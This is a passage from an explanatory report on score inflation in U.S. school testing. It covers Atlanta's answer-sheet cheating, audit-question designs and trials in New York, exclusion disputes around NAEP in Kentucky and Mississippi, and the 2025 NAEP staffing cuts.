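Neither of Jacob and Levitt's signals would have been ideal for Atlanta. If adults had changed a student's answers every year since first grade, the student's scores might never have jumped. Sass and colleagues lacked the individual answer sheets needed to look for suspicious patterns, so they relied on erasures. The monitored 2010 test, however, was something like a retest of the whole district.

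### What happened to the students

Sass and colleagues at Georgia State University followed the 11,553 students from the flagged classes. Teachers had not changed every student's answers. More than a third of the students in flagged reading classes had two or fewer wrong-to-right erasures. Teachers were more likely to change the answers of weaker students, who had more mistakes to correct.

To estimate whose answers had been changed, the researchers used erasures from 2013, when they believed the cheating had ended, as a baseline. That year, 95 percent of students had no more than four wrong-to-right erasures in reading or language arts and no more than five in mathematics. The researchers counted students as affected if their 2009 erasures exceeded the threshold in at least one subject. They identified 7,064 students whose answers had probably been changed. The count includes some students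 who had corrected many of their own answers, and it leaves out those who were only given answers before or during the test.

The researchers then compared affected students with others who had similar backgrounds and the same score on the monitored 2010 test. Some comparisons were between students who had been in the same classroom in 2009. From 2011 to 2014, affected students scored 0.06 to 0.14 SD lower in reading and 0.06 to 0.12 SD lower in language arts, depending on the year and the comparison. That is roughly a quarter to a half of what a middle school student normally gains in a year. In mathematics, affected students who had been in grades 1 and 2 in 2009 scored 0.06 to 0.10 SD lower, but those who had been in grades 3 to 6 showed no clear loss. Attendance changed by at most about one school day a year, and the researchers found little sign of worse behavior.

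False scores likely contributed to the losses by hiding students who needed extra help. Wilson and colleagues found that some children missed special educational assistance because their reported scores were too high. Teachers may also have put less effort into lessons if they expected to correct students' answers later. The study could not separate these explanations.

It may also have underestimated the harm. If the cheating had already set a student back by spring 2010, that student's 2010 score would have been lower too. The researchers would then have compared the student with others who had always been weaker, and would have missed the earlier loss.

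## Can new test forms or hidden audit questions replace an outside test?

NAEP couldn't show which Atlanta schools had really improved, and retesting every school under supervision, as Chicago did with some classrooms, would amount to a second testing program. So researchers have looked for ways to guard against score inflation within the high-stakes test. The most obvious is to use questions that teachers haven't already seen.

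### When schools keep the same form

Many American schools in the 1980s used commercial norm-referenced tests, which compared students with a national sample. The publisher tested the sample once, and schools then used the same form and comparison for years. A student at the 60th percentile had outscored 60 percent of the original sample, not 60 percent of that year's students.

This makes it more plausible that every state using such tests was above average, as Cannell found. People named the finding after Lake Wobegon, a fictional town where all the children are above average. If a publisher had tested its sample in 1978 and children everywhere had improved by 1986, every state could legitimately score above the 1978 average. But schools could get the same result by teaching questions they had seen before. Cannell mostly blamed cheating and lax security, according to the Nonpartisan Education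 Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research*. State averages alone can't show which explanation is right.

The 1991 study by Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Lorrie Shepard offers better evidence, because the district they studied had changed tests. In 1987, the first year of the new test, the average third-grade mathematics score fell by about half a school year. By 1990 it had climbed back to about its level in the old test's last year.

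The 1987 drop does not seem to have come from a stronger national sample for the new test, against which the same children would have ranked lower. If it had, the third graders to whom the researchers gave the old test in 1990 should have done better on it than on the new one, but they did about half a school year worse. Apparently the children of 1986 and 1990 knew about the same amount of mathematics, and each group was good at the test in use at the time. Changing tests had removed the inflation, but only for about three years.

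### What new questions can't prevent

A state can also rotate several forms of its own test. With three forms, each one comes back every third year, and any teacher who kept a copy can prepare students for it. Writing a new form every year makes old copies useless for memorizing answers.

Teachers can still prepare students for the kind of question they expect, as the parallel-form results in the 1991 study suggest. Developers usually write each new form to the same blueprint, so new questions can be as predictable as New York's were.

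Most states also need to repeat some questions for equating, and coaching on these questions can inflate the whole scale. Suppose students answer 60 percent of all questions correctly in the first year. In the second year they know no more mathematics, but their teachers have drilled them on questions like the repeated ones. They now get 70 percent of the repeated questions right and 60 percent of the new ones. The test developers conclude that students have improved and that the new questions are harder than last year's. They adjust the scores upward to compensate, and the state reports a gain even though students have not improved.

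Kentucky's state test in the 1990s reused some questions once and others twice, which allowed Koretz and Sheila Barron to look for signs that teachers were drilling old questions. If teachers in the schools with the largest gains had been doing this, their students should have scored relatively badly on new questions. Koretz and Béguin report no such pattern in reading, but a modest pattern in three of the four comparisons in mathematics. They suspect that the method missed some of the inflation because Kentucky's new questions looked a lot like its old ones.

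Koretz and Béguin think it would be impractical for a state to make its entire test unpredictable, because developers would have to write so many new kinds of question and because forms with little in common are hard to equate.

### Rewarding ranks instead of scores

The economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed a way to avoid equating in *Pay for Percentile* (2012). Their plan rewards teachers for how their students rank against similar students elsewhere who took the same test in the same year, so nobody needs to know whether this year's form was harder than last year's.

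Officials would first match each student with others who started the year at the same level. At the end of the year, they would count how many of the matched students each student outscored. For a teacher with n students, the index is:

index = (1/n) × Σ (share of matched students that student i outscored)

Suppose a teacher has three students, each matched with 10 other students, and they outscore 7, 5 and 6 of their matches. The teacher's index is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.6, and the bonus is proportional to it. A test that was harder for everyone would lower the scores but leave the ranks the same, so the state could replace every question and change the formats each year.

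The plan makes an unpredictable test possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the state kept writing tests from the old blueprint, a teacher could still move up by coaching. Teachers would also gain nothing from helping the teachers they compete with.

The ranks also could not show whether students were learning more than before, because the statewide average index is always about 0.5, whether every class improves or every class gets worse. To follow the trend, the state would need another test, preferably one that teachers have no reason to prepare for. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues for separate tests because a test that measures students consistently from year to year has to stay much the same, which makes it easy to coach for when officials also use it to judge educators. Barlevy and Neal's plan could reduce inflation,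 but it would increase the need for an outside test.

### How a self-monitoring assessment works

Koretz and Béguin's self-monitoring assessment adds some less predictable audit questions to the predictable test. Students who have learned the subject should improve on both kinds of question, but students whose teachers have mainly prepared them for the usual questions should improve more on those than on the audit questions.

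The designers first have to decide what the scores should represent. Koretz and Béguin complain that people often confuse this with the contents of the test. Around the time of the No Child Left Behind Act, a panel convened by NAEP's governing board concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm gains on a state's test, partly because the two tests might differ in format. Koretz and Béguin reply that few people who use the scores care about the format. If students can solve a problem only in the state's usual format, that is a reason to doubt the gain.

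Next, the designers search old forms, scoring rules and test preparation books for patterns. Repeated features are fairly easy to find, but noticing what the test leaves out is harder because the designers have to keep the whole subject in mind.

They then write two kinds of audit question. Content questions cover important material that the test usually omits. Style questions cover familiar material in an unfamiliar way. For example, an audit question could allow a calculator and use a right triangle whose missing side isn't a whole number, which would catch students who had only memorized the 3:4:5 ratio.

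A third kind of audit question might also work, one that looks like another question but requires different mathematics. People in the study of GRE mathematics questions found these especially hard. Such questions might identify students who respond to how a problem looks. Koretz and Béguin mention the idea but don't develop it.

Each student can take the ordinary questions plus one of several sets of audit questions. The test then covers more of the subject without taking much longer. NAEP distributes its blocks of questions among students in a similar way.

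### Calculating inflation from the difference

Audit questions may simply be harder than ordinary ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove anything. The designers need to know how large the gap was before teachers had adapted to the test. Let N be the percentage of repeated ordinary questions that students answer correctly, and A the percentage of audit questions. If both were in the test from its first year, the estimated inflation by year t is:

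inflation = (N in year t − A in year t) − (N in year 1 − A in year 1)

Suppose students get 64 percent of the ordinary questions and 56 percent of the audit questions right in the first year. Three years later they get 76 and 60 percent. The gap has grown from 8 points to 16, so 8 of the 12 points gained on ordinary questions are suspect. This calculation assumes that test preparation didn't help with the audit questions. If it did, inflation would look smaller than it is.

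Percentages can mislead because a gain of 5 points from 50 percent isn't the same as a gain of 5 points from 90 percent. Koretz and Béguin use a standard statistical model instead, in which the probability that a student answers a question correctly is:

P = γ + (1 − γ) × e^(α(θ − β)) / (1 + e^(α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the student's proficiency, β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students, and γ is the chance of guessing the answer. For a question with four choices, γ is 0.25. If α is 1 and β is 0, a student with a proficiency of 0 has a 62.5 percent chance of answering correctly. If coaching lowers the question's difficulty to −0.5, the chance rises to about 72 percent, even though the student's proficiency is still 0.

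Analysts can fit this model twice, first assuming the ordinary questions have kept their original difficulty and then letting that difficulty change. If the second version fits much better, and the ordinary questions have become easier relative to the audit questions, scores are probably inflated.

It is hard to decide when to add the audit questions. In the first year, nobody knows which patterns the test will repeat or which ones teachers will exploit. By the third or fourth year the patterns are clear, but scores may already be inflated. Worse, if developers use drilled questions to put the new audit questions on the scale, the audit questions will seem harder than they are, and students' poor results on them will look normal. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which deal with this problem in different ways.

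| When audit questions enter the test | How analysts find the original gap | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First year, same set every year | From first-year results | Designers must guess the patterns, and teachers may learn the questions |
| First year, several sets in turn | From first-year results | Designers must still guess the patterns |
| After a few years | They can't, so they compare groups of schools | Earlier inflation in the state as a whole stays hidden |
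| Some in the first year, more later | Through the first set | The test needs more room, and the first set must stay free of coaching |
| After a few years, with help from another state or district | Students there answer both kinds of question | Those students may try less hard or follow a different curriculum |

The last design needs cooperation from schools that have little to gain from it. Low student effort is also a serious risk. In one high school tryout that Koretz and Béguin knew of, most students didn't answer the difficult written questions.

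They expected the third design to be one of the most common. Without a first-year gap, it can't measure score inflation across the state, but it can compare inflation between groups of schools. Suppose the gap between ordinary and audit questions is 16 points in schools with rapid gains and 9 points elsewhere. If the audit questions are equally hard for both groups, the first group has 7 points more inflation than the second.

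### Three trials in New York

New York was a good place to test the idea because state officials had already admitted that their scores were misleading. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, report that the average eighth-grade mathematics score on the state test rose nearly seven times as much in the testing program's first three years as the state's average NAEP score did over a four-year period that included those years. The researchers therefore didn't need to prove that scores were inflated and could test whether audit questions would detect the inflation.

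They ran three trials with mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8. In the first two, they chose the questions themselves and used four types. Some questions covered material in NAEP or the Massachusetts standards that New York's standards left out, some covered New York standards that the state had never tested, some went slightly beyond a narrowly worded standard, and some presented a familiar standard in a new way. For example, if a standard covered several ways of moving a shape on a grid but the state had tested only rotation, an audit question could cover another. Most of the questions came from published tests, including NAEP and the state tests of Massachusetts and Pennsylvania.

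The third trial was unplanned. New York lengthened its tests in response to the concerns about inflation and added questions on standards it had not tested before. Koretz and colleagues treated the new questions as audit questions.

| Trial | Students | Audit questions per student | Who chose the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tryout of new questions | Small random samples | 6 | Researchers | Small samples and possibly low effort |
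| Regular state test | Large samples, with schools in four similar groups | Up to 4 | Researchers | Very few audit questions |
| Longer state test with newly tested standards | Very large samples | More than in the other trials | State's contractor | Only one type of audit question |

None of the trials had results from the testing program's first year, so the researchers compared groups of students. They focused mainly on students who had scored three points or less below the Proficient mark the year before. Schools gain the most from getting these students to Proficient, so they are likely to give them the most test preparation. For each student, the researchers subtracted the percentage correct on audit questions from the percentage correct on ordinary ones. They then checked whether the difference was larger for students just below the mark.

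In fourth grade, seven sets of questions gave results precise enough to interpret, and the gap was significantly larger for these students in all seven. In six of them, a result that strong would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Schools with more of these students also tended to have larger gaps in the two trials with large samples, though not in the small tryout.

The results for poverty were weaker. In the trial with newly tested standards, poor students had larger gaps than others, but the effect was only about a third as large as the one for scoring just below the mark. Schools with more poor students also had larger gaps.

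A mismatch with the state's standards, the usual objection to NAEP audits, can't explain most of the fourth-grade results. Five of the seven sets contained only questions that fit New York's standards, and those sets generally gave stronger results than the two made up of outside material.

Another explanation, harder to dismiss, is that the audit questions may have been somewhat more difficult, which would affect students in the middle most. Very strong students may get nearly everything right, and very weak ones may guess at nearly everything, so neither group would show much of a gap. Students in the middle could get 65 percent of the ordinary questions right and 50 percent of the audit questions without any coaching, and students just below the Proficient mark may well be in that group. Koretz and colleagues assume that differences in difficulty don't vary much between groups, since many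 of the audit questions differed from ordinary ones only in small details. This is reasonable for close matches, but less certain for questions on whole standards that the state had never tested.

### Why some audit questions failed

The method worked less well in the higher grades. Most of the seventh-grade audit questions were barely harder than the ordinary ones, which suggests that they weren't unfamiliar enough. The researchers had changed as little as possible so that any difference in results would come from test preparation. Several eighth-grade questions worked so poorly in the first trial that the researchers replaced them in the second.

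The short audits were also very imprecise. When two scores have the same spread, the reliability of the difference between them is:

reliability of difference = (average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose the ordinary questions have a reliability of 0.90, four audit questions have a reliability of 0.40, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.55. The reliability of the difference between the two scores is then only (0.65 − 0.55) / 0.45, or about 0.22. In New York it was often lower. Five of the eight fourth-grade sets reached 0.10, but only two of the sets in grades 7 and 8 did. Koretz and colleagues excluded sets below 0.05 from their main results. With so much noise, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. Longer audits and averaging over whole schools would both help.

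One of the failures may reflect an improvement in the test. In one of the higher grades, the newly tested standards gave a reliable audit score, but students did about as well on them as on the rest of the test. The ordinary questions had also become harder that year, so the state may have succeeded in making the whole test less predictable. An audit can't find a difference between predictable and unpredictable questions if the test no longer has any predictable ones. But the result would look much the same if the audit questions had become predictable too.

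These trials show that audit questions can detect a pattern consistent with inflation, at least in fourth-grade mathematics. They don't show how much of New York's gain was false, or that a state could safely use four or six questions to judge a single school.

Audit questions would also miss some kinds of cheating. A student who had seen leaked answers to the ordinary questions would still have to work out the audit questions. But the Atlanta educators who corrected answer sheets after the test could have corrected the audit answers too, raising both scores.

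### Would a larger pool of questions work better?

In *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, a commentary on Koretz and Béguin's proposal, Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010) discuss computerized adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers. Students see different questions, so one student's memory of the test is less useful to the next. An adaptive test needs a large and varied pool of questions to stay secure, and a statistical model that suits the test.

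The variety of a question pool matters more than its size. Students couldn't memorize 2,000 questions, but if developers wrote them all from 40 templates, teachers could coach students on the templates. A pool without such patterns would solve the problem, but developers would have to write it, and Koretz and Béguin gave that work as a reason not to make the whole test unpredictable. They need only a few unusual questions because they accept that the rest of the test will be easy to predict.

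Another suggestion in response to the proposal was the duplex design, which R. Darrell Bock and Robert Mislevy described in 1988. It uses many overlapping forms to produce both a score for each student and detailed results for groups. This would leave fewer untested topics to neglect. Audit questions could be added to check whether the wider coverage had worked.

The political objection may be the hardest to answer. Everyone in an accountability system benefits from rising scores, and audit questions can only leave the reported gains unchanged or make them look worse. Koretz and Béguin conclude that someone without a stake in the scores may have to run the audit. New York's officials agreed to the trials after they had publicly conceded the problem. The federal government helped pay for the research with a five-year grant of about $1.56 million to Harvard, which ended in 2016, according to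 the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*. The Nonpartisan Education Review quotes Koretz as writing in 2020 that neither self-monitoring assessments nor Barlevy and Neal's plan had affected practice.

### How soon would teachers recognize the audit questions?

No trial has run long enough to show whether new test forms or hidden audit questions can replace an outside test. Ordinary questions can lose their novelty quickly. In the 1991 study, the district's scores returned to their old level about three years after it changed tests, and Koretz and Béguin note that much of the inflation on a new test often comes in its first few years.

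Audit questions might last longer, because teachers have less reason to study them. In New York's regular state test, they took up space reserved for trying out new questions, which didn't count toward students' scores. The researchers reused many questions from the first trial in the second, and the fourth-grade results held up. But only small samples of students had seen the questions the first time, so this is weak evidence about the effects of years of statewide use.

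Teachers would have more reason to study the audit questions if a state used them to mark down schools that looked suspicious. If true inflation stayed at 8 points but each year another fifth of the preparation carried over to the audit questions, the audit would show 8 points of inflation in the first year, then 6.4, 4.8 and 3.2. Officials might think that teachers had given up coaching, when the teachers had extended it to the audit questions.

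Koretz and Béguin suggest several ways to slow this down. Designers can prepare several sets of audit questions in the first year and use each one only occasionally. They can also give the first set to only a sample of students, so that it is still new to most students the following year. Above all, they should avoid repeating the same features from one audit question to the next, so that there is no pattern to find and the best preparation is to teach the subject.

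Designers can also keep adding new audit questions, but they have to use the older ones to put the new ones on the same scale. If teachers have learned to coach for the older questions, the new ones will seem harder than they are, and the audit will understate inflation. Koretz and Béguin recommend checking for this with outside data, such as results from students in a place that doesn't use the high-stakes test.

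## Can a low-stakes measure stay free of pressure?

NAEP works as an audit test because schools have little reason to prepare for it. But officials have more reason to care about its results each time someone uses them to judge their state. Beverly Hall, for instance, used NAEP results to defend Atlanta's state test scores. In *Want to Confirm State Test Scores?* (Olson, 2002), Gary Phillips, then acting head of NCES, recalled that three decades earlier NAEP "was basically a research activity" and few people paid attention to how it chose its students. By 1999 there was a public dispute about this in Kentucky.

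### Kentucky's missing students

Kentucky's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, a statistically significant gain. Vice President Al Gore announced the 1998 results in person, at an event attended by political supporters, according to the Lexington Institute's *Can Americans Trust Their National Report Card?*, an article critical of the results. Richard Innes, an airline pilot who often criticized the state's education policies, was among the first to point out that Kentucky had also excluded more students from the test. The share excluded because of a disability or limited English had risen from 3.9 to 8.9 percent.

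Other states had the same problem. Wise (1999), in *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP 1994 to 1998 Grade 4 Reading*, notes that gains tended to be larger where exclusions had risen more. California was one exception. The Lexington Institute points out that it gained 5 points while excluding fewer students than before.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company that ran NAEP for the government, tested a worst case by removing the lowest-scoring students with disabilities from the 1994 results until each state's exclusion rate matched its 1998 rate. In Kentucky, removing all students with disabilities took out only 3.7 percent of the total, so ETS also removed the lowest-scoring of the remaining students, another 1.3 percent. Kentucky's gain was then no longer significant. Maryland's gain also lost significance, but no other state's did.

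Kentucky's education commissioner, Wilmer Cody, who also sat on NAEP's governing board, asked for another analysis. NCES hired Lauress Wise, whose organization did research for the state and had access to scores on KIRIS, the state test. Wise matched the students in the NAEP sample with state records by school, age, sex, race and disability, and used the KIRIS scores to estimate how the excluded students would have done on NAEP. The estimates averaged about 200. When Wise added back enough of these students to restore the 1994 exclusion rate, the gain fell from 5.9 points to 5.1, or to 5.4 if the students added back were those with the mildest disabilities. Both gains were still significant.

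*Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports Innes's objection that about three quarters of the excluded students had received help on the state test, such as having the questions read to them. NAEP did not allow such help. A student who hears a passage read aloud may understand it without being able to read it, so the KIRIS scores could have made the excluded students look like better readers than they were.

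Wise's own figures give the objection some support. Students with disabilities or limited English who did take NAEP in 1998 averaged about 177, so the excluded students are unlikely to have been able to average 200. If they had also averaged 177, including them would have cut the gain to about 3.8 points, at the edge of statistical significance. This is only a rough check, because it relies on 52 tested students. It suggests that reading in Kentucky probably did improve, but that exclusions could account for about a third of the reported gain.

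The analysis also relied on KIRIS, the same state test whose gains were in doubt because of NAEP results. Inflation that raised every KIRIS score equally would not have affected the analysis, since Wise used only how far students were from the average. But extra help for one group could have distorted it.

Nobody showed that Kentucky had excluded students to raise its score. But NCES declined to pay for more research on the 1998 results, and the problem of student exclusions remained. The governing board considered flagging results when a state's exclusion rate changed by more than 3 percent, but reversed itself several times, according to Carolina Journal's *NAEP Test Score Trends in Doubt*.

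### Using NAEP to confirm state results

Under President George W. Bush's original plan for No Child Left Behind, a sample of students in each state would take NAEP every year to confirm progress on the state's own test, according to the Heritage Foundation's *A Guide to the NAEP Academic Achievement Test*. The House and Senate each passed a version of the law with bonuses and sanctions for states based partly on NAEP trends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Educational Testing*. These incentives would have made NAEP a high-stakes test for state governments, though not for individual schools.

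Conservatives in the House opposed federal sanctions and worried that a national test could lead to a national curriculum. In December 2001, supporters of NAEP gave up the sanctions to keep the test in the bill. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Sanctions Stripped From Education Bill* (2001) quotes a disappointed Senator Evan Bayh as saying, "No one wanted to sanction a state in an election year." Under the final law, a state's NAEP scores had no effect on its federal funding.

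The Education Department still said it would use NAEP to help "verify" state results. A committee of the governing board looked at data from eight states to see whether this was feasible. It recommended "informed judgment" instead of a strict statistical test and wanted to give states the benefit of the doubt. Koretz and Béguin later criticized the committee for accepting any growth on NAEP as confirmation.

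That is a very weak check. A state that gained 0.40 SD on its own test and 0.01 SD on NAEP would pass. About half of all states with no real improvement would also pass, through sampling error alone.

Some people feared that even this would put NAEP at risk. "NAEP has never gored anyone's ox," the board member Edward Donley told Olson, but he expected attacks once its results began to contradict the states' own. Robert Linn, who had worked on the 1991 study of score inflation, also worried about the higher stakes. The plan to confirm state results stayed informal. In 2007, more than five years after the law passed, the Education Department still had not published official guidance on how to do it, according to *Using NAEP to Confirm State Test Results* (Stoneberg, 2007). Researchers such as Ho made the comparisons instead.

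The Congressional Research Service identified a less obvious risk, that states would rewrite their standards to resemble NAEP's frameworks. The law barred federal officials from using NAEP to influence what states taught. Although this prohibited actively persuading states to adopt NAEP's content, the governing board considered "influence by good example" acceptable.

NAEP did become more secure in one respect. Contractors took over the state-level tests, which local teachers had previously given.

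### The dispute over Mississippi

In 2013, Mississippi passed the Literacy-Based Promotion Act. The state began screening young children for reading problems, trained teachers in methods that emphasize phonics, and sent coaches to some of its weakest schools. Starting in spring 2015, third graders also had to pass a reading test to enter fourth grade, unless they qualified for an exemption.

Mississippi's fourth-grade reading average on NAEP rose from 209 in 2013 to 219 in 2024, while the national average fell from 222 to 215, according to figures in *Is U.S. Schooling in a Liberal Politics Education Crisis?* (Carnoy, 2026). The state moved from 49th place to a tie for about eighth. Journalists called it the "Mississippi miracle," and other states began to copy the law.

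The statisticians and education researchers Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026) argue in *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)* that most of Mississippi's gain came from holding back weak third graders, who then did not take the fourth-grade test. The state held back 9.6 percent of third graders in 2018–19, 9.4 percent in 2021–22 and 7.2 percent in 2022–23. The researchers estimate that holding back students at these rates would raise the NAEP average by at least 0.25 standard deviations, even if nobody read any better.

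An early version of their article also said that Mississippi tied for 50th place in mathematics in both fourth and eighth grade, when it actually ranked 16th and 35th. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed this out in The Argument's *A lot of people are way too eager to declare Mississippi a myth, part I*, reports that they admitted the mistake at once and had it corrected before publication. The argument about reading does not depend on the mistake.

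The Mississippi Department of Education disputed the mathematics ranks and the account of retention. It said that 5,049 third graders failed the reading test in 2018–19, but 4,131 of them moved up with exemptions. Of the 3,379 students held back that year, only 918, or 2.6 percent of all third graders, were held back for failing the test. The department also noted that students who repeat third grade get intensive help and take NAEP later if they are sampled.

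The figure of 918 probably understates the law's effect. It implies that schools held back another 7 percent of third graders for other reasons, about twice the total rate before the law. The new policy may have led some schools to hold back weak readers on other grounds. The department's point about repeating students is more important because it affects the calculation.

### How much can holding students back raise an average?

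If scores follow a bell curve and the lowest-scoring share p of students disappears, the average of the rest rises, in SD units, by:

boost = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / (1 − p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the curve below which a share p of students fall, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. For 9 percent, the point is 1.34 SD below the average and the height is 0.162. The boost is 0.162 / 0.91, or about 0.18 SD. With an SD of about 36 points, that is a little over 6 points on NAEP. To get the 0.25 SD that Wainer and colleagues estimate, the state would have to remove between 13 and 14 percent of students. They suggest that retention in earlier grades adds to the third-grade rate, but say they do not know how the rates combine.

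Removing 9 percent of students would raise the average by at most 0.18 SD, and only if they were exactly the lowest scorers. Schools can't choose that precisely. Some students with very low scores receive exemptions, and others do badly on the state test but better on NAEP.

The larger problem is that the students come back. Suppose the state holds back the lowest 9 percent every year, and each student repeats third grade once. These students average about 1.80 SD below the mean. In the first year they are missing from fourth grade. From the second year on, each fourth grade is missing its own weakest readers but includes those from the year before. If the extra year of school raises their scores by g, the lasting effect on the average is:

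0.91 × 0.178 + 0.09 × (−1.80 + g) ≈ 0.09 × g

If they learned nothing in the extra year, the average would return to where it started. If they gained 0.4 SD, the lasting effect would be about 0.04 SD, or just over 1 point. Part of that effect would be real, since those students would finish fourth grade as better readers, though a year older.

The timing matters too, because NAEP tests reading only every other year. Mississippi First's *The Truth About Mississippi's NAEP Gains*, a defense of the results by an education nonprofit in the state, works out which fourth graders had faced the third-grade test. The table adds the returning students to that analysis. The retention rates since 2015 come from Skeptic's *The Mississippi Miracle*, in which Robinson and Wainer restate their case. The earlier rates come from Mississippi First, and the scores come from Carnoy.

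| NAEP round | State's average score | Third graders held back the previous spring, so missing | Third graders held back a year before that, so returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 214 | About 3% | About 3% |
| 2017 | 215 | 5.6% | 8% |
| 2019 | 219 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 2022 | 217 | Reading requirement suspended | No figure |
| 2024 | 219 | 7.1% | 9.4% |

Half of the 10-point gain came by 2015, before the reading requirement had affected any fourth grader in a NAEP sample. The next large rise came in 2019, when the share of students missing from fourth grade because they had been held back was about the same as before the law. NAEP never tested the fourth grades that followed the two years with retention above 9 percent. In 2017, 2019 and 2024, more students were entering fourth grade after being held back than were missing from it.

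Robinson and Wainer calculate in Skeptic that removing 5.6 percent of students should have raised the 2017 average by about 4 points. Since the average rose by only 1 point, they conclude that retention explains the whole gain and that the rest of the law may have lowered scores. But they leave out the students who were returning that year and the 3 percent whom schools already held back before the law.

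They also point out that exemptions rose from 3.6 percent of third graders in 2017–18 to 17.6 percent in 2023–24, which they take as a sign that children are no better prepared for fourth grade. Much of the increase came in 2018–19, when the state raised the pass mark. Exempted students still move up to fourth grade and can take NAEP, so the exemptions don't raise its average by excluding them.

Other estimates of the selection effect are small. Gregory Camilli of Rutgers University, writing in *NEPC Review* (2026), reports that the economist Noah Spencer estimated it at about 1 NAEP point in a 2024 study. Camilli's own simulation, based on Mississippi's 2013 scores, gave a similar figure of 1.07 points. He assumed that the law held back an extra 2.4 percent of students, most but not all of them among the weakest readers. If they had all been the very weakest readers, the figure would have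 been 2.36 points. The simulation did not add these students back when they would have reached fourth grade a year later, so the lasting effect could be even smaller.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, was at first more sympathetic to the skeptics. In a passage quoted in *Selection Effects* (2025), he called it "undeniable" that "some large chunk" of the improvement came from holding back the weakest students, but found it hard to put a number on this. About a week later, in *More on school reform, this time New Orleans* (2025), he wrote only that selection must explain some of the gain. Carnoy, an education economist at Stanford, thinks Mississippi's 9 percent retention rate might account for a relatively large share of the gains since 2013, but the dates in the table make that unlikely.

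Piper's strongest evidence against the skeptics is that high scorers improved too. Between 2005 and 2024, the score at the 90th percentile rose from 249 to 262. Even permanently removing the lowest 9 percent of students would raise that score by only about 2 points. However, much of the rise may predate the law. Camilli compared smoothed trends in Mississippi with those in Louisiana, a similar state that had no third-grade reading requirement at the time. From 2013 to 2019, Mississippi gained 10.6 points more than Louisiana at the 10th percentile but only 0.9 points more at the 90th. This could mean the law helped weak readers, as intended, or that weak students did better because they were a year older.

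Changes in testing conditions are harder to rule out. Skeptic reports that the share of Mississippi's fourth graders classified as having disabilities for NAEP rose from 9 percent in 2003 to 20 percent in 2024, and that the share taking the test with accommodations such as extra time rose from 1 to 12 percent. Piper (2025), in *The case against the Mississippi miracle, part II*, checked NAEP's technical records and found that Mississippi did not report more students with disabilities than other states. Both could be right, since a state can rise quickly to an ordinary level, but for an audit the change over time matters more than the level. Accommodations can raise the scores of students who would have taken the test anyway, but they can also lower the average by bringing in students whom schools would once have excluded, as in Kentucky.

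### Teaching toward NAEP

Some of Mississippi's gain could be score inflation even if selection explains little of it. An auditor can look for changes in who takes a test by counting students, but can't detect coaching or reallocation from enrollment records.

In 2015, Mississippi revised its state test and consulted NAEP's frameworks to make sure the two matched, according to a governing board press release quoted by Camilli. This gave schools a reason to teach what NAEP tests, because preparing students for the state test would also prepare them for something like NAEP. Teachers could do this without breaking any rules or obtaining any NAEP questions.

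Camilli cites a 2018 study of four districts in which third graders spent more than 11 hours on state tests in 2014–15. In the two low-performing districts, teachers stopped covering new content after the third quarter and switched to daily test preparation. In fourth-grade mathematics, Mississippi improved strongly on NAEP's questions about numbers and operations but much less in geometry. We would expect this pattern from reallocation, but the Common Core standards also emphasized numbers, so teachers may simply have been following the curriculum.

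As in the five-skill example, a close match between the two tests hides some of the inflation. A state that models its test on NAEP could therefore narrow the gap without reducing inflation.

A third test would help, but the available ones are poor substitutes. Mississippi's eighth-grade reading score on NAEP has risen by only 2 points since 2005, compared with 15 in fourth grade. Robinson and Wainer take this as evidence against lasting improvement. Camilli replies that the effects of other well-known programs have also faded as children got older. Robinson and Wainer also note that in both 2018 and 2025, Mississippi had the second-lowest reading score among the eight states that require all eleventh graders to take the ACT, a college admission test, though a state can improve considerably without moving up in a ranking of eight.

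### What protects NAEP

NAEP's best protection is still that it produces no scores for schools or students. Outside staff give the test, and each student sees only a few of the questions, so falsifying a state's result would require cooperation across many schools. The Kentucky and Mississippi disputes did not involve falsified answers.

These protections don't cover decisions made before the test. NCES draws the sample, but its fourth graders can come only from the students whom schools have promoted, and a student's disability status affects whether and how they take the test. The frameworks are public because people need them to understand the results. A governor or state superintendent can influence all of this through policy, and has an interest in a higher state average.

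State officials also help run NAEP. The law reserves places on its governing board for governors, legislators and school officials, which gives states a say in a test they must take part in. Cody was on the board when Kentucky's results were questioned, and Phil Bryant, the governor who oversaw Mississippi's reading law, joined the board more recently, according to Skeptic. There is no evidence that either altered a result, and NCES, not the board, produces the scores. But this separation offers less protection if NCES is short of money or staff.

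### Cuts in 2025 and the partial recovery

NAEP costs about $190 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the Education Department's 2025 budget, according to APM Reports (2025). In March 2025, the department dismissed many NCES employees. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office set up by the Trump administration, also wanted to halve NAEP's spending, KQED reported.

In April, the governing board canceled more than a dozen tests planned for the following years. Schwartz (2025) reported in *Fewer Subjects, Students, Data Points* that the cuts affected some subjects and grades, and some state and city samples. The board kept the main reading and mathematics tests in grades 4 and 8, which most audits rely on and federal law requires. These tests are the most expensive part of the program, so the cancellations saved much less than half of the cost.

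The loss of staff may have been more serious. WBHM's *A new Nation's Report Card shows drops in science, math and reading* reported that only two senior employees were still assigned to NAEP, and that NCES needed help from other parts of the department to publish the latest results. Former employees told K-12 Dive that they had been responsible for making sure contractors' work met high standards. The 2024 science results came out later than planned, according to the American Statistical Association's *National Center for Education Statistics*. The department later approved at least eight new positions so that NCES could run the 2026 and 2028 tests.

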